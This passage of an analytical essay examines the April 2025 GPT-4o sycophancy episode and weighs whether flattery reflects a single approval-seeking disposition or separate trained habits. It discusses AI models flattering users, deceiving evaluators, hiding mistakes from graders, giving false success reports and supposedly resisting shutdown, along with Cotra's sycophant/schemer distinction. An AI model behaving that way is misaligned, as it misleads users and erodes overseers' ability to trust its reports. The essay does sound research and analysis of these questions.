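|---|---|---|---|
| More sycophancy where the feedback punished it | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| New ways of winning approval that training never rewarded | Likely | Unlikely | Possible, if they are kind |
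| More criticism once approval depends on candor | Likely | Only where training rewarded it | Unlikely |
| Other forms change when an intervention targets one | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |

If GPT-4o was sycophantic in a domain where users had marked sycophancy down, the rewards in that domain would not easily explain it. The public record of the April update doesn't establish that this happened. Nobody outside OpenAI knows where users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favored correction, and the press published no case in which the model abandoned a plain fact that it could otherwise state correctly. Even a clear case would leave some doubt about whether a single approval-seeking disposition was responsible, since a reward model can apply a crude preference for agreement too widely, and sycophancy can spread through training data that looks neutral.

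A way of winning approval is new only if training had not already reinforced it. For example, a model that developers had rewarded only for pleasant conversation might start telling users that their code had passed tests the model never ran. None of the April replies is so clearly new. One boldly flattered the inventor of a gag product by suggesting a $30,000 investment, but users had been asking ChatGPT about business ideas for years and may well have rewarded similar encouragement.

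Later anecdotes have the same weakness. In a 2026 blog post, *Advanced AI sycophancy*, Goedecke suspects that newer models are becoming more effective at flattering "smart, neurotic information workers". If so, the models might have worked out what such people like, but training would also produce subtle compliments directly if these users rated them above crude ones. Some people have also described GPT-4o as resisting its own shutdown, because users' protests helped to bring it back after OpenAI removed it in August 2025. But people who had grown fond of a flattering chatbot would have protested whether or not it was trying to survive.

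Of the observations in the table, only a model becoming more critical with a user who values candor counts strongly against the explanation that the model is merely warm. This is easy to test badly, because a model told to "be brutal" may criticize simply because it follows instructions. In a better test, the researcher would tell the model that the user gives high ratings to reviewers who find serious flaws, without asking for criticism. The researcher would then check whether the model was more critical than it was after an irrelevant remark of the same length. The situation would also need to be unlike those in training, because the model could have learned a habit of criticizing such users there.

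No such test of the April update is public. The emergency system prompt doesn't count because it gave the model an instruction rather than information about what users would approve of. The closest evidence on record is that the model complimented a user who complained about sycophancy, but a model that sought approval clumsily might have done that too.

Users have sometimes noticed that flattery depends on whose work the model is judging. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, Goedecke mentions having earlier advised people to pretend that someone else wrote their work, to counteract the praise. If this works, it fits two explanations equally well: the model seeks the user's approval and has less to gain by praising a stranger's work, or it simply has a habit of praising anything a user calls "my essay."

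If training a model only to stop overpraising essays also made it stop validating delusions, that would suggest a single approval-seeking disposition behind both behaviors. Neither the emergency prompt nor the rollback was that narrow. Steering experiments on open models come closer, and they changed praise and factual agreement largely separately.

The record therefore contains none of the four observations in a usable form. Nobody is known to have looked for them while HH was available, so this gap isn't evidence that they wouldn't have appeared. If the invented numbers are about right, an undecided person should stay close to 53%.

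### Why sycophancy can look like one trait

The behavior itself may point to a single disposition. People who read the screenshots immediately recognized a flatterer, and psychologists can test whether the traits behind such an impression occur together. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 877 people in three samples each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a list of statements. The researchers cut the list from 30 statements to eight, which formed three groups. "Uncritical agreement" covers supporting the user's view without questioning or disputing it. "Obsequiousness" covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to win the user's favor. "Excitement" covers enthusiasm about the conversation and the user.

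Ratings on the three groups of statements tended to rise together. Hierarchical omega, which estimates how much of the variation in total scores reflects something common to all the statements, was 0.70 in the second sample and 0.61 in the third. This is decent evidence of a general factor of perceived sycophancy. But a model with only that factor fitted the third sample's ratings significantly worse than one with three related factors, so perceived sycophancy also has three distinguishable parts.

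Part of the overlap came from the chatbots' instructions. In these two samples, the researchers had told one set of chatbots to be agreeable and flattering and the other to challenge the user's view, so any measures of agreement and flattery would rise together across the two sets. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, assuming the sets were equally large, suggests that the difference in instructions would produce a correlation between agreement and obsequiousness of about 0.50 in the second sample and 0.30 in the third, even if the two were unrelated among chatbots with the same instructions. The observed correlations were 0.61 and 0.49.

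The remaining link between the facets could come from the chatbots or from the people judging them. A reader who finds a chatbot fawning may also judge its agreement more harshly. To separate these effects, the researchers propose making chatbots that are high in one facet and low in the others, but haven't done so yet.

Automated raters seemed to blend the facets even more than people did. In a fourth study, three language models rated all 838 conversations in the collection that the human raters' conversations came from. On a five-point scale, people had rated the sycophantic chatbots about 0.4 points more excited than the challenging ones, while GPT-4 rated them about 2.2 points more excited. GPT-4 may have detected enthusiasm that people missed, or it may have inferred enthusiasm from the flattery. A developer who relies on an automated grader needs to know which, because a grader that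 doesn't separate the facets of sycophancy will tend to show them all rising or falling together.

Even if the chatbots had received no instructions, a general factor in people's ratings would not show that a single mechanism inside the model produced the behavior they rated. Restaurants with good food tend to have attentive waiters, so diners' ratings of the food and the service would probably show a general factor of quality. Cooking and waiting on tables are still different skills, and a careful owner can hire for both. Similarly, a reward signal could strengthen several separate habits in a model.

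The three facets also affected raters differently. Raters were less inclined to use a chatbot they found obsequious and more inclined to use one that seemed excited, while uncritical agreement made hardly any difference. A reward based on these onlookers' reactions could therefore have reduced flattery while increasing enthusiasm. But the users whose ratings shaped the April update were reading replies to their own messages, and people are often more tolerant of flattery directed at them.

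Experts' judgments also look more unified when averaged than they do individually. When Ye and colleagues had experts rate how sycophantic 24 behaviors were, the reliability was 0.96 out of 1 for the group's average ratings but only 0.18 for a single expert's. The experts agreed much more about the cause, with 88.7% attributing sycophancy mainly to RLHF or other training on preferences. That agreement doesn't favor a shared disposition over the broad-signal account, which also traces the behaviors to such training.

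### How people read the episode

OpenAI treated the April update as a failure of its training signals and review process, and chose its remedies accordingly. In its earlier post, the company promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. In the later post, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to what its expert testers noticed. Willison (2025) approved of the later post and compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug".

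On this reading, the model did not deceive its evaluators, since no release test measured sycophancy and staff who talked to HH noticed the flattery anyway. A model that flattered the public but not its testers would have been much more alarming. Still, the episode was more than a product-quality problem. OpenAI itself raised concerns about mental health and risky behavior, and described people's growing use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as one of its biggest lessons.

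The remedies also have limits. Developers can write tests only for problems they have thought of. Long-term satisfaction is still a kind of approval, and a user whose delusion ChatGPT has supported for six months may be very satisfied.

Before the rollback, Steven Adler told Goldman that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He based this on the model being sycophantic even though OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on avoiding sycophancy. Writing as sjadler after the rollback, he described the model as disobeying OpenAI's goals and deceiving users with false flattery.

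The mismatch shows that training failed to produce the behavior OpenAI wanted, but not that the model had a goal of its own. A spelling checker that keeps changing "its" to "it's" behaves contrary to its maker's wishes without wanting anything. "Deceiving" also implies that the model could tell the praise was undeserved. One test would be to ask it for a neutral assessment of the same business plan without saying whose it was. A much less favorable answer would show that the model's praise departed from its own assessment, but not that it gave the praise to win approval.

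If Adler is literally right, the episode is a warning about evaluation, because a model that pursues approval as a goal has a reason to hide its mistakes from whoever is grading it. Good test results would become less trustworthy as the model became more capable. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay contrasted such models, which it called "sycophants", with "schemers", which have their own agendas and behave well only until they have power. A sycophant could mislead evaluators to win their approval without being a schemer. A model with a set of flattering habits would be neither a sycophant in this sense nor a schemer. Adler's more modest point, that developers can't yet give a model precisely the values they intend, holds whichever description is right.

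Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was more concerned with where this kind of training leads. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025), he argued that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement" and that this would produce "increasingly misaligned models". A clumsy attempt to fool people does little damage, but a smarter model might succeed. Mowshowitz also thought that a model rewarded often enough for sycophancy might develop a general drive toward it that would be very hard to remove. This is close to the shared-disposition account, which the April screenshots don't establish.

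His warning about the future doesn't depend on such a drive. If raters prefer a confident report of success to an honest report of failure, and can't tell when the confident one is false, training will favor false reports, even in a model with no general tendency to seek approval. The episode is fair evidence for the first step of this argument, that optimizing for users' reactions can produce behavior the developer never wanted. It offers less support for the rest, which depends on raters failing to notice false reports, because users recognized the worst of the flattery within days.

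Others attribute sycophancy mainly to product incentives. Goedecke, who works for a company that builds AI tools, calls it a "dark pattern", an interface design that tricks people into doing something they would rather not do. He argues that developers train models to win thumbs-up ratings and public contests in which users vote for the answer they prefer, and that flattery helps with both. The anthropologist Webb Keane, quoted by Time, calls sycophancy a strategy for producing addictive behavior.

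Some readers objected to Goedecke calling sycophancy a dark pattern, arguing that a dark pattern has to be intentional and that sycophancy emerged from training. He replied that an unsubscribe button broken by accident traps people just as well as one broken on purpose. That is a reasonable point about harm, but in making it he gives up the claim about intent. He also maintained that sycophancy is largely deliberate, but he relied partly on Mikhail Parakhin's remark about memory profiles, which has no clear link to the April update.

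Lambert argued that the episode was a training and evaluation error rather than malice. He reported that the leading people who train model behavior at several laboratories don't have user retention "remotely on their radar", and pointed out that longer conversations cost OpenAI money. Lambert knows the field well, but retention can affect a model even if the people who train it don't think about it. For example, it can influence which version the company releases, as it may have done with HH.

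This kind of incentive can exist without anyone planning to exploit it. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported research by Myra Cheng in which people preferred an AI that affirmed them to one that told them they might be wrong, and trusted it more. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or try to repair the situation. Cheng and her co-authors concluded that this creates "perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist", because the feature that causes harm also keeps people using the product.

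If incentives are the main problem, the episode is more a warning about companies than about models. Esben Kran, founder of the AI safety research firm Apart Research, told VentureBeat that he feared companies would learn to make the same behavior less noticeable. That would mislead users and outside evaluators, but the developer would be responsible, and researchers who looked inside the model for a wish to be liked might find nothing. Kran's team built DarkBench, a benchmark that scores sycophancy separately from attempts to keep users attached to the chatbot. The version of GPT-4o they tested had the lowest sycophancy rate of any model, a reminder that a low score for one version is weak evidence about the next.
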